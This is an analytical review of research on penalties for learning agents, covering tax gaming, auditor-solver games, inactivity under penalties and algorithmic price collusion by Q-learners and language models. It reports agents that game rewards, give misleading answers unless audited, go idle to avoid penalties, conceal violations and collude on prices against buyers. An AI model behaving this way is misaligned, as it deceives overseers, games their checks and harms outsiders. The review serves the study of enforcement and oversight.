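In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), one of the earliest large experiments on automated policy design, learning agents found a way to avoid tax. Four or ten agents in a simulated economy gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for coins. Each agent's reward rose with its coins after tax and fell with its labour. Each episode had ten tax years. At the start of each year a planner, also a learning program, set a tax rate for every income bracket, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the agents.

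High earners learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which saves tax when rates fall as income rises. The table compares two tax schedules for an agent that earns 200 coins over two years. One takes 40% of the first 100 coins each year and 10% of the rest, and the other reverses those rates.

| Income in each year | Total tax when rates fall with income | Total tax when rates rise with income |
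|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 200 and 0 | 50 | 50 |

An agent that moves income between years does the same total work and earns the same total income, so it loses almost nothing by doing so. Zheng and colleagues did not see agents game taxes this way under a version of the United States federal schedule, whose rates rise with income. An earlier version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2020), found that agents did so under both the planner's taxes and a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, because both had lower rates on the highest incomes.

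The planner outperformed the Saez formula despite the gaming. With four agents, it scored over 8% higher on a measure of total welfare that gives more weight to low earners, and over 12% higher on the product of equality and productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The 2020 version reported a 16% gain on the product of equality and productivity. All these results include the effects of gaming, so they don't show how much better the policy would have done if agents had not shifted their income. The amount of tax that agents saved wouldn't show this either, because the simulation returns tax revenue to the agents.

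Zheng and colleagues also found that past data can mislead a designer about how agents will respond. The Saez formula needs an estimate of elasticity, or how strongly income responds to the share of each extra coin that an agent keeps. A standard regression on the agents' incomes and taxes gave an estimate of about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to agents' effects on one another, which the formula leaves out.

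One such effect moved part of a tax burden to agents that did not owe the tax. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder, the only agent that earned that much, bought less wood and stone. Prices and the volume of trade fell, and so did the incomes of the two least skilled agents, which earned most of their coins by selling materials. The builder could cause this by responding to its own tax, without aiming to shift the burden.

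### Moving to a lower tax

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, study avoidance across borders. Each of several governments taxes its own households, which choose how much to work and save. Each government also sets a tax rate τ on capital, and if the average rate across governments is $\bar{\tau}$, its stock of capital *K* changes by

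$$\Delta K = -\varphi\,(\tau-\bar{\tau})\,K$$

where φ sets how easily capital moves. With φ at 0.5, a government whose rate is 10 percentage points above the average loses 5% of its capital at that step, and a government below the average gains some.

The governments and households trained with a method that introduces this competition gradually. With two groups, income inequality was 5.0% lower than with standard independent learners, wealth inequality was 4.9% lower, and economic output was 4.1% higher. Capital flight is a built-in rule of the simulation, so the experiment shows that governments can learn to set taxes despite avoidance, but not that taxpayers would learn to move their capital.

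### When the enforcer also learns

So far we have assumed that the probability of detection is fixed. But if the enforcer is another self-interested agent, it may check less often once violations become rare. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this with a solver that may answer honestly or misleadingly and an auditor that decides whether to check the answer.

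A misleading answer earns the solver an extra Ω, and the solver loses Δ if an audit exposes it. Honesty therefore pays when the probability of an audit, multiplied by Δ, exceeds Ω. The auditor earns *B* for catching a misleading answer, pays *A* for each audit, and loses a further *F* if the answer was honest. If Δ exceeds Ω and *B* exceeds *A*, the only equilibrium has both sides randomising:

$$\text{share of answers audited} = \frac{\Omega}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{share of honest answers} = \frac{B-A}{B+F}$$

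Suppose Ω is 2, Δ is 4, *B* is 3, and *A* and *F* are both 1. The auditor then checks half the answers, and half the answers are honest. Doubling the solver's penalty, Δ, to 8 reduces the share of answers audited to a quarter but leaves the honest share at one-half. Raising *B* from 3 to 9 increases the honest share to 80%. In this equilibrium, a larger penalty for the solver reduces auditing without increasing compliance, which depends on the auditor's own rewards.

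Learners may not settle at that equilibrium, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as generally unstable. As misleading answers become rare, the auditor checks less, and misleading answers become rewarding again. The researchers therefore used a program that kept changing both agents' rewards during training, and tested it on two language models. The solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor tried to write a test that the code would fail.

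With changing rewards, the share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%, while with fixed rewards it stayed at about 60%. On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver trained with changing rewards again submitted the least wrong code, but it declined to answer far more often and solved fewer problems than a solver trained with a simple fixed reward. Each condition had only one training run, so the results only suggest that rewards for the enforcer matter, and part of the improvement came from answering less.

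### Stopping altogether

An agent can avoid all penalties by doing nothing. Suppose an attempt at a task succeeds with probability *σ*, for a reward of 1, and incurs an average of *e* penalties of 0.1 each. Without the reward, an attempt is worth −0.1*e*, so any agent that ever makes a mistake does best by not trying. With the reward, an attempt is worth making only if *σ* exceeds 0.1*e*. A beginner that succeeds 5% of the time and makes two mistakes per attempt loses 0.15 per attempt on average. If it succeeded half the time and made one mistake per attempt, it would gain 0.4, but it may stop trying before it becomes that good.

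In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) tested this by training a language model to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. They deducted reward for every step that produced an error. With this penalty and no reward for completing a proof, success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, each with a different random seed. When they also rewarded useful steps, one run reached perfect success and the other two still collapsed. The model kept working in every run under all three reward signals that contained no penalty.

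They attribute part of the problem to the training method, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, a reward for success cannot distinguish between them. Only the penalties can, and they favour whichever attempt did the least. Li and Shi propose four rules for avoiding this trap:

1. Penalise a specific act that a program can check, such as deleting a database. A penalty for lack of progress gives the agent a reason to take no steps, because it then takes no unproductive ones.
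2. Keep the reward for completing the task as the main reason to act, and use the penalty only to influence how the agent goes about it.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the act that complies with the rule. Removing the credit made learning slower and less stable.
4. Make sure that the agent tries the compliant act during training, and that it cannot fake that act.

The fourth rule matters because an agent cannot learn from a reward it never receives. In one task, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could change a protected file. The agent never tried this sequence, so it did not learn it from either a reward for success or credit for the correct steps. A single demonstration led it to succeed every time.

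Li and Shi tested the combined approach on a benchmark of real computer commands, with five training runs per condition. Agents trained with penalties and a reward for success committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for agents trained only on success. They also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so they had not become passive. But both groups solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so it is unclear whether the penalties would affect a more capable agent's success.

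Other designers have also encountered inactivity. Zheng and colleagues phased in labour costs and taxes during training, because high early losses can discourage agents from continuing to learn. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor and rewarded it for declining to answer, it declined almost every problem.

Li and Shi's evidence comes from single agents. The basic arithmetic also applies to games with several agents, because each agent still compares acting with doing nothing, given what the others do. Their rules need more care in these games, because Li and Shi chose constraints that an agent could respect while still completing its task, whereas defection in a social dilemma is profitable. A reward for success can keep an agent active, but it also makes defection attractive, so the penalty still has to exceed the gain from defecting.

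Doing nothing can also be a form of defection. Suppose a designer penalizes every agent that enters the Cleanup orchard while the river is dirty. An agent can avoid the penalty by cleaning the river or by standing still until another agent cleans it. Standing still takes no effort, and if every agent does it, they all avoid the penalty but no apples grow. The designer would need to reward cleaning directly, as the third rule suggests, or make each agent's share of the apples depend on its cleaning.

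### When compliance is the best response

Agents will probably comply when the penalty depends on the harm itself and no other response would leave them better off. Garrido-Merchán gives a standard traffic example. Drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 1 unit of time and a narrow road that takes *x*, where *x* is the share of drivers on it. The narrow road is never slower, so all drivers take it and each trip takes 1. A toll of *x* on the narrow road raises its total cost in time and money to 2*x*. Half the drivers then move to the wide road, and the average travel time falls to 0.75.

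Now suppose that drivers can dodge the toll at a cost of 0.1. They move back to the narrow road until its travel time plus 0.1 equals 1, which happens when 90% of them use it. Every driver then bears a total cost of 1, so the toll's whole benefit is gone. The same happens at any dodging cost below 0.5. A penalty that works well when nobody can avoid it may therefore achieve nothing when avoidance is cheap.

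Several clear examples of compliance come from settings with little room for avoidance. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) trained a Q-learner that could reach its goal quickly by polluting or more slowly by taking a detour. With only its own reward, it mostly polluted. A simple subsidy led it to take the detour more often early in each episode, which reduced pollution and raised total welfare. Cheang and colleagues' agents likewise learned to stay within their regulator's limit. Neither experiment tested what the agents would do if they could hide their pollution or consumption.

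Agents must also give enough weight to penalties that arrive later. If defecting gains 2 now and brings a certain fine of 3 in the next round, it is unprofitable only when the discount factor is above two-thirds. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained small language models to set prices against a partner that punished price cuts by copying them. Models that counted future rewards learned to keep their prices up, while models that counted only the current round undercut the partner. Complying with a partner's threat can harm buyers, and prices may stay high even after a designer penalises retaliation (see the next section).

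Agents may keep breaking a rule because the penalty is too small, rather than because they have found a way to avoid it. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a language model acting as a warden fined other models that were setting prices as competing firms. The fines came to only a few percent of profits and generally had little effect on collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) enforced its rules with warnings, fines and possible suspension, and collusion between models fell substantially across 90 runs per condition. Stating the rules in the prompt without enforcing them had small and inconsistent effects. The two studies used different market games and enforcement systems, so the size of the fines may not be the only reason their results differ.

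### Evidence that would decide the question

A decisive experiment would count actual violations separately from the ones the detector flags. This is easy in a simulation, because the program records every agent's actions. Researchers could train learners in the prisoner's dilemma above with and without the option to conceal, at fines on either side of 1.67, 2.5 and 5. If avoidance is the normal response, defection should continue at fines between 2.5 and 5 when concealment is available and stop when it is not. If agents cooperate in both cases, concealment matters less in training than the best-response calculation suggests.

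The experiment would also have to vary the length of training and the amount of exploration. An agent that complies after a short run may not yet have discovered that it can get more reward by avoiding the penalty without complying. If compliance disappears with more exploration, the early result is weak evidence of how agents will behave when they keep learning after release. Reporting the group's original reward would also show whether agents avoided violations by doing nothing.

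*InvestESG* is a larger game that already has most of what such a test needs. Companies can meet investors' demands through real emission cuts or through greenwashing, and the simulation tracks climate risk separately from the scores. Researchers could train companies at several values of β, which sets how much cheaper greenwashing is. If scores stayed high while emission cuts shrank and climate risk rose, the companies would be avoiding the penalty. If companies kept cutting emissions even when greenwashing was much cheaper, something other than the score would be keeping them compliant, and a designer would want to identify it before relying on it.

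## Whether penalties can break up cooperation that harms outsiders

A designer who oversees competing sellers usually wants less cooperation, unlike the designer in most of the games so far. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price, and their profits are the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. "Cooperate" then means keeping the price high, and "defect" means undercutting. Each seller earns 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one seller undercuts, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. The payoff table leaves out the buyers, who pay the high prices. Keeping prices high together is collusion, which is cooperation that raises the agents' rewards but harms outsiders.

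The same numbers could describe two villages that keep a shared river clean, which also benefits everyone downstream. A penalty that depends only on how the players treat each other would be the same for the villages as for the sellers.

### How retaliation keeps prices high

In a single round, undercutting is the dominant strategy, so the buyers need no protection. If the sellers meet repeatedly, each can threaten to answer an undercut. Suppose each keeps its price high until the other undercuts, and then undercuts in every later round. With a discount factor γ, keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting if

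$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds when γ is at least 0.5. With γ at 0.9, a seller that undercuts gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in every later round, for a discounted loss of 18.

The threat works only if the sellers would carry it out. Once a rival has switched to the low price for good, a seller earns 1 per round by retaliating and 0 by keeping its price high, so it retaliates. Suppose the designer penalizes a seller for each defection that follows a defection by its rival. If the penalty is above 1, retaliating earns less than 0, so the seller does better to keep its price high and the threat is no longer credible.

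A shorter punishment can remain credible under a much larger charge. Suppose the sellers answer an undercut with two rounds of low prices, then return to high prices, and restart the two rounds whenever either seller skips one. With γ at 0.9, the undercutter loses at least 3.42, more than the 2 it gained. The other seller now has a reason to pay the charge, because it can return to earning 3 per round only by completing the low-price rounds. This threat remains credible up to a charge of about 13.8. The designer therefore has to consider every possible punishment when setting the charge, not just the harshest.

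Any such charge would also weaken the villages' cooperation, which may depend on the same threat. Peer sanctions in social dilemmas work similarly. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of separating harmful from useful coordination. They warn that harsh sanctions could make agents too cautious to cooperate even when cooperation would help everyone.

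### Threats or a side effect of learning

Researchers disagree about whether learning agents keep prices high through threats. Much of the debate stems from an experiment that Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published in 2020. They had Q-learners set prices in a simulated market where a cheaper seller attracts more customers, but not all of them. The learners had no instructions to collude and could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other retaliated.

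Studies of this kind usually report a collusion index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

The competitive profit is what each seller earns in the one-round Nash equilibrium, and the monopoly profit is what each earns when they maximise their joint profit. An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means full collusion. In the table above, an average profit of 2.5 gives an index of 0.75. The index measures how much the sellers earn but doesn't show why they earn that amount.

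Some evidence also comes from real markets. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software raised profit margins only if several competitors used it. That pattern fits collusion but does not show whether the software used threats.

Earlier theoretical work had found that Q-learners may cooperate even when they cannot observe past moves. Such learners cannot retaliate, so their cooperation must be a side effect of how they learn. Bertrand and colleagues, who include Calvano, wanted to know whether learners that remember the last round could also learn a policy with a real threat. They studied two agents that share one table of estimates, and proved that the agents can go through three stages:

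1. Both agents start by defecting in every round. This lowers their estimate for defecting after mutual defection, until cooperating looks better.
2. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. This lowers their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation.
3. Eventually they cooperate after mutual cooperation as well, and keep cooperating.

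The final policy is called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. If one agent defects alone, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. The proof requires a small learning rate and initial estimates that are optimistic enough about cooperation. It also requires a discount factor above

$$\frac{T-R}{R-P}$$

With the payoffs used here, this equals 1, so no discount factor is high enough. A single round of punishment takes 2 from the defector, but only after a delay, so it can't outweigh an immediate gain of 2. If mutual cooperation paid 4 instead of 3, any discount factor above one-third would be high enough.

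The result shows that simple learners can reach an equilibrium that includes a threat, but it does not show that the threat made them cooperate. In the version without exploration, both agents use the same estimates and start from mutual defection, so they always make the same move and never see a lone defection. They would retaliate against one only because they started out defecting in every situation and have had no experience of this one to change that. Bertrand and colleagues also prove convergence for agents that explore a little and so sometimes defect alone.

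Another way to test the role of threats is to use a very low discount factor. In *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024) had two Q-learners with a discount factor of only 0.05 run competing platforms, each charging one price to buyers and another to sellers. With that discount factor, permanent retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma above would lower an undercutter's discounted payoff by about 0.11, far less than the 2 it gained. The platforms still reached an average collusion index of about 0.3 over 2,500 simulations. The index was higher when users gained more from having other users on the same platform.

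Chica and colleagues consider their results consistent with learned tacit collusion, which is collusion without communication, but their update rule makes this hard to accept. As printed, the rule adds the discounted value of the best action in the *current* situation, where standard Q-learning uses the next one. That amount is the same for every action, so a learner following the rule would compare actions only by their immediate profit and could not learn to avoid actions that provoke retaliation. The rule may be misprinted, but even under the standard rule, retaliation would have little effect on the learner's choices at a discount factor of 0.05.

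*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* tests for threats directly. It copies a running market, forces one agent in the copy to deviate for one round, and compares the other agent's behaviour in the two markets. In Calvano's pricing game, a Q-learner responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the agent that cut first lost money, which supports the view that threats matter.

The same test gave the opposite result in a simulated financial market. There, Q-learners colluded by trading less than they would under competition, which limited their effect on the price. When one was forced to trade more, its rival did not react, and the deviation earned an extra 23% of a round's competitive profit. The learners held back because random price movements had made aggressive trades look bad early on, and they had stopped trying them. The problem went away when the update rule also revised the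 estimates for actions not taken. Each explanation therefore seems right in some markets, and a penalty on retaliation can address only one of them.

### CURB's measure of retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose such a penalty as part of a method called CURB. It measures how differently agent *j* acts after its rival has defected and after its rival has cooperated:

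$$D_j = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl|\,\pi_j(a \mid \text{rival defected}) - \pi_j(a \mid \text{rival cooperated})\,\bigr|$$

This is called the total variation distance. Suppose an agent charges the high price 90% of the time after its rival did so, but only 20% of the time after an undercut. The probabilities of the high and low prices each change by 0.7, so $D_j$ is 0.7. $D_j$ is 1 for an agent that always matches its rival's last move and 0 for an agent that ignores it. CURB multiplies $D_j$ by the penalty weight *w* and subtracts the result from the agent's reward.

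The program has to decide which prices count as defection. It records the last 500 rounds and counts a price below the recent median as an undercut. To avoid penalising unrelated changes, it also requires the agent's own average price to be lower after an undercut.

An agent that always plays the one-round equilibrium ignores the past, so it incurs no penalty. Ordinary competition away from that equilibrium may still be penalised. According to *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, a seller that maximises only its current profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit that a rival cuts. Total variation distance measures how often a price changes but not by how much, so a seller that always lowers its price slightly can score as high as one that starts a price war. The penalty could therefore discourage the price competition that buyers want.

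### The bound on the weight

The theory builds on Dilip Abreu's 1988 simple penal codes. A simple penal code specifies how the players normally behave and how play continues after each player's deviation, and it must be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Sivachandran and Paleja first prove that any code with a real punishment produces a minimum amount of retaliation. In any such code, $D_j$ is at least *L*/*G*, where *L* is the average reward per round that a punished agent loses and *G* is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

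Their main theorem covers two players. It states that Q-learning with the penalty cannot settle on a code that uses punishment if

$$w > \frac{G}{L/G - 2m}$$

where *m* is the largest share of wrong labels when the program sorts actions into cooperation and defection. In the prisoner's dilemma with permanent retaliation, *G* is 5 and *L* is 2, so the minimum retaliation is 0.4. With perfect labels, the weight has to exceed 12.5. If one label in ten is wrong, it has to exceed 25, and if one in five is wrong, the theorem gives no guarantee.

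In their proof, Sivachandran and Paleja suppose that Q-learning has settled on a policy that retaliates. They then construct an alternative that always acts as though the rival had cooperated. This alternative has a $D_j$ of zero, so it avoids the penalty, and it earns at most *G* less per round from the game itself. If the weight exceeds the bound, the agent saves more in penalties than it can lose from the game, so the alternative is better. They conclude that Q-learning could not have settled on the retaliating policy.

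### Why the proof does not cover a Q-learner

That conclusion does not follow, because a Q-learner compares the estimated values of individual actions in each situation, not whole policies. Since $D_j$ describes the whole policy, the penalty is the same whichever action the agent takes now.

One example is permanent retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of 20, which is well above the bound. The agent's $D_j$ is 1, so it loses 20 per round, or 200 in total after discounting. The table shows what its two options are worth once its rival has switched permanently to undercutting. In the second row, the agent keeps its price high for one round and then retaliates.

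| Action now | Value without the penalty | Value with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 10 | −190 |
| Keep the price high | 9 | −191 |

Retaliation is better by 1 in both columns, and a larger weight would not change this. If Q-learning can settle on a retaliating policy without the penalty, it can settle on the same policy with it.

Sivachandran and Paleja note in their proof that the penalty is the same for every action and leaves the agent's preferred action unchanged. A few steps later, they assume that the policy a Q-learner settles on must be the best of all policies. This is true when the reward depends on the situation and the actions, but not when it depends on the policy itself. The argument would work for a training method that compared complete policies by their total shaped reward and kept the best.

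In the program they actually ran, each action has a small effect on the immediate reward. The program adds the latest round to its record before it measures retaliation. If half of the 500 rounds count as undercuts, one response can change $D_j$ by at most 1/250. At a weight of 0.2, this changes the reward by at most 0.0008, on a scale where each seller's monopoly profit is 1. The effect is larger when undercuts are rare, and could reach 0.04 with only five in the record.

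The tested weights, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.5, also fall short of the theorem's bound. For two sellers that split the monopoly profit and punish by competing forever, the bound is about 0.7 in the game where firms choose quantities and more than 2 in the pricing game. The pricing figure assumes a unit cost of 1, which reproduces the reported competitive price of 1.47, although the paper's description of the game sets it to zero. The experiments therefore show how the method performs but do not test the theorem.

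### What happened to the collusion index

Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge that the penalty also misses the case where two sellers always charge the monopoly price, whatever the other does. These sellers never retaliate, so the penalty never applies to them. Either could gain by undercutting the other, but it may have stopped exploring before it learned this.

To address this, they add "belief injection." Every 100 rounds, the program inserts five invented experiences into each agent's training. In each one, the agent undercuts a rival that keeps its price high, and receives the profit it would really have earned in that round. This raises the agent's estimate of what undercutting is worth.

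They tested the combined method on two Q-learners in Calvano's pricing game, with 20 training runs per condition. The first three rows below show their results for the full method and for ordinary learning.

| Training | Effect on the collusion index |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.88 |
| Penalty with weight 0.2, plus invented experiences | 0.003 |
| Penalty with weight 0.5, plus invented experiences | 0.002 |
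| Penalty with weight 0.2 alone | Partial reduction |
| Invented experiences alone | Close to ordinary learning |

The average price fell from about 1.82 to 1.47. With both parts in place, a weight of 0.05 had little effect and 0.1 reduced collusion only partly.

The penalty did seem to remove retaliation. After training, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price. An ordinary learner cut its own price in response, but a learner trained with only the penalty, at a weight of 0.5, did not react. Since the proof does not explain this, the cause may lie in the learning process. A deduction lowers the estimated values of the actions an agent is taking, while actions it has not tried recently keep their old estimates and look better by comparison. The penalty may therefore push agents out of a retaliating policy by making them try other actions. An experiment could test this by deducting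 an equally large amount unrelated to retaliation.

The method also worked in the quantity game, where a weight of 0.5 brought the index to zero. Giving firms only a noisy signal of what their rivals had done reduced collusion less than the method did. With three sellers in the pricing game, a weight of 0.2 only partly worked, but 0.5 brought the index close to zero. The method also substantially reduced collusion between agents that used neural networks instead of tables.

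Owners have a reason to leave this penalty out, as they do with other built-in penalties, so a regulator or platform would need authority over how the sellers are trained. The method also cannot affect agents that do not learn from a reward.

### A penalty for charging more than average

Chica and colleagues propose a penalty based on prices rather than reactions. As Idowu and colleagues describe it, a platform pays a penalty ρ when its price exceeds the market average. The collusion index falls sharply as ρ rises and approaches zero when ρ is large.

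It is not obvious why this works. If the average covers both platforms in the same round, two platforms that charge the same high price pay nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty would apply only to a seller whose rival has undercut it:

| | Other keeps price high | Other undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep price high** | 3 | −ρ |
| **Undercut** | 5 | 1 |

A seller that undercuts still gains 2 and then loses 2 per round to permanent retaliation, so high prices remain an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least 0.5, whatever the size of ρ. Retaliating is even more attractive than before, because a seller that doesn't retaliate incurs ρ.

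The fall in the index is easier to explain as an effect on learning. While the agents explore, their prices often differ, and the penalty falls on the one with the higher price. Each agent therefore learns early that high prices are risky, and the two may never both charge them. This would fit the evidence that threats matter little at a discount factor of 0.05. If this explanation is right, the penalty might have much less effect on agents that have already learned to collude.

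A penalty of this kind can also penalize sellers who charge more than average for innocent reasons, such as higher costs or a better product. CURB avoids this problem because it depends on how a seller reacts, but it misses high prices that are sustained without threats.

### Language models that learned to keep prices high

Language models can respond to penalties in two ways. Training can change the model itself, or a model with fixed weights can read about the penalty in its prompt and choose differently. The main experiments on collusion differ in this respect:

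| Experiment | Agents | How the penalty reached them |
|---|---|---|
| CURB | Q-learners and neural-network learners | Deducted from the training reward |
| Chica and colleagues | Q-learners | Deducted in the learning update |
| *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained agents | Small language models | A rival's price cuts lowered the profits they learned from |
| *Institutional AI* | Prompted language models | Notices in the prompt, and fines deducted from their profits |

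*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* did not include a designer who tried to prevent collusion. As the previous section noted, some of its models learned from a rival's price cuts to keep prices high. The study trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model against different partners, paired each trained model with a copy of itself, and then forced one of them to cut its price by 10%.

| Trained against | Profit with a copy, compared with competition | Copy's response to the cut | Did the cut pay? |
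|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About the same | None | Unclear |
| A rival that copied its last price | 1.50 times | None | Yes |
| A rival that undercut unless punished | 1.49 times | Matched it in full | No |

The last two pairs earned almost the same profit for different reasons. The model trained against a rival that copied its prices never learned to punish, so nothing enforced the high prices that its copies charged. CURB's measure would be zero for this pair, so its penalty would not apply. The model trained against an undercutting rival learned to match price cuts, so two copies of it could enforce high prices on each other, and CURB's penalty would apply. But nobody has tested CURB on language models.

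The enforcement was fragile. The last row describes one training run, and copies enforced high prices in only four of the nine runs. Even in those four, price cuts of up to 5% were profitable. The models did not learn on their own to start a price war, which would have deterred the undercutting rival, because they almost never tried one. When the researchers forced some price wars into training, the models learned to use them, but mostly in situations like those where they had been forced.

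Of nine pricing agents prompted only with a description of the market, only GPT-5.2 retaliated against price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Several others wrote about price wars or retaliation but did not carry them out. A designer who looked for collusion only in what models write could therefore wrongly conclude that these models punish price cuts.

### Language models that read the rules

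*Institutional AI* tried to stop prompted models from colluding. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. They could collude by dividing the market so that each firm dominated one product. The six pairings matched GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with copies of themselves and with each other.

A monitoring program looked for signs that firms were dividing the market, such as a firm producing almost entirely one product. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35% of a round's profit, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations. As a last resort, it suspended the firm. A firm that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits to reduce its fines. As with the fines discussed earlier, the expected penalty should at least match the gain from breaking the rule.

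| 90 runs per condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Monitoring, notices and fines | 5.6% | 24.4% |

Average collusion fell in all six pairings under the full system. Collusion between two copies of GPT-5 Mini was somewhat worse with the written ban alone than with no rules.

In each round, the models read the recent history, including their profits, and a notice of their current status, the possible penalties and how to return to good standing. They could then change their plans, but no training took place, so they did not learn from the fines as a Q-learner would. The program deducted fines from profits. Over the 90 runs, it issued 427 fines, 303 warnings and 12 suspensions.

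The experiment does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. The written ban never changed, while the notices explained what the program was monitoring and how firms could recover. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better information. Sending the same notices without collecting fines would show how much.

The results also don't show how much buyers gained. The monitoring program and the collusion score both used market concentration and specialisation, so firms could improve their score by avoiding the signs of market division without competing harder. Total profit fell by about 16%, but fines account for part of that. Prices and total output would better measure the effect on buyers, and forcing one firm to deviate would show whether the others would still punish it.
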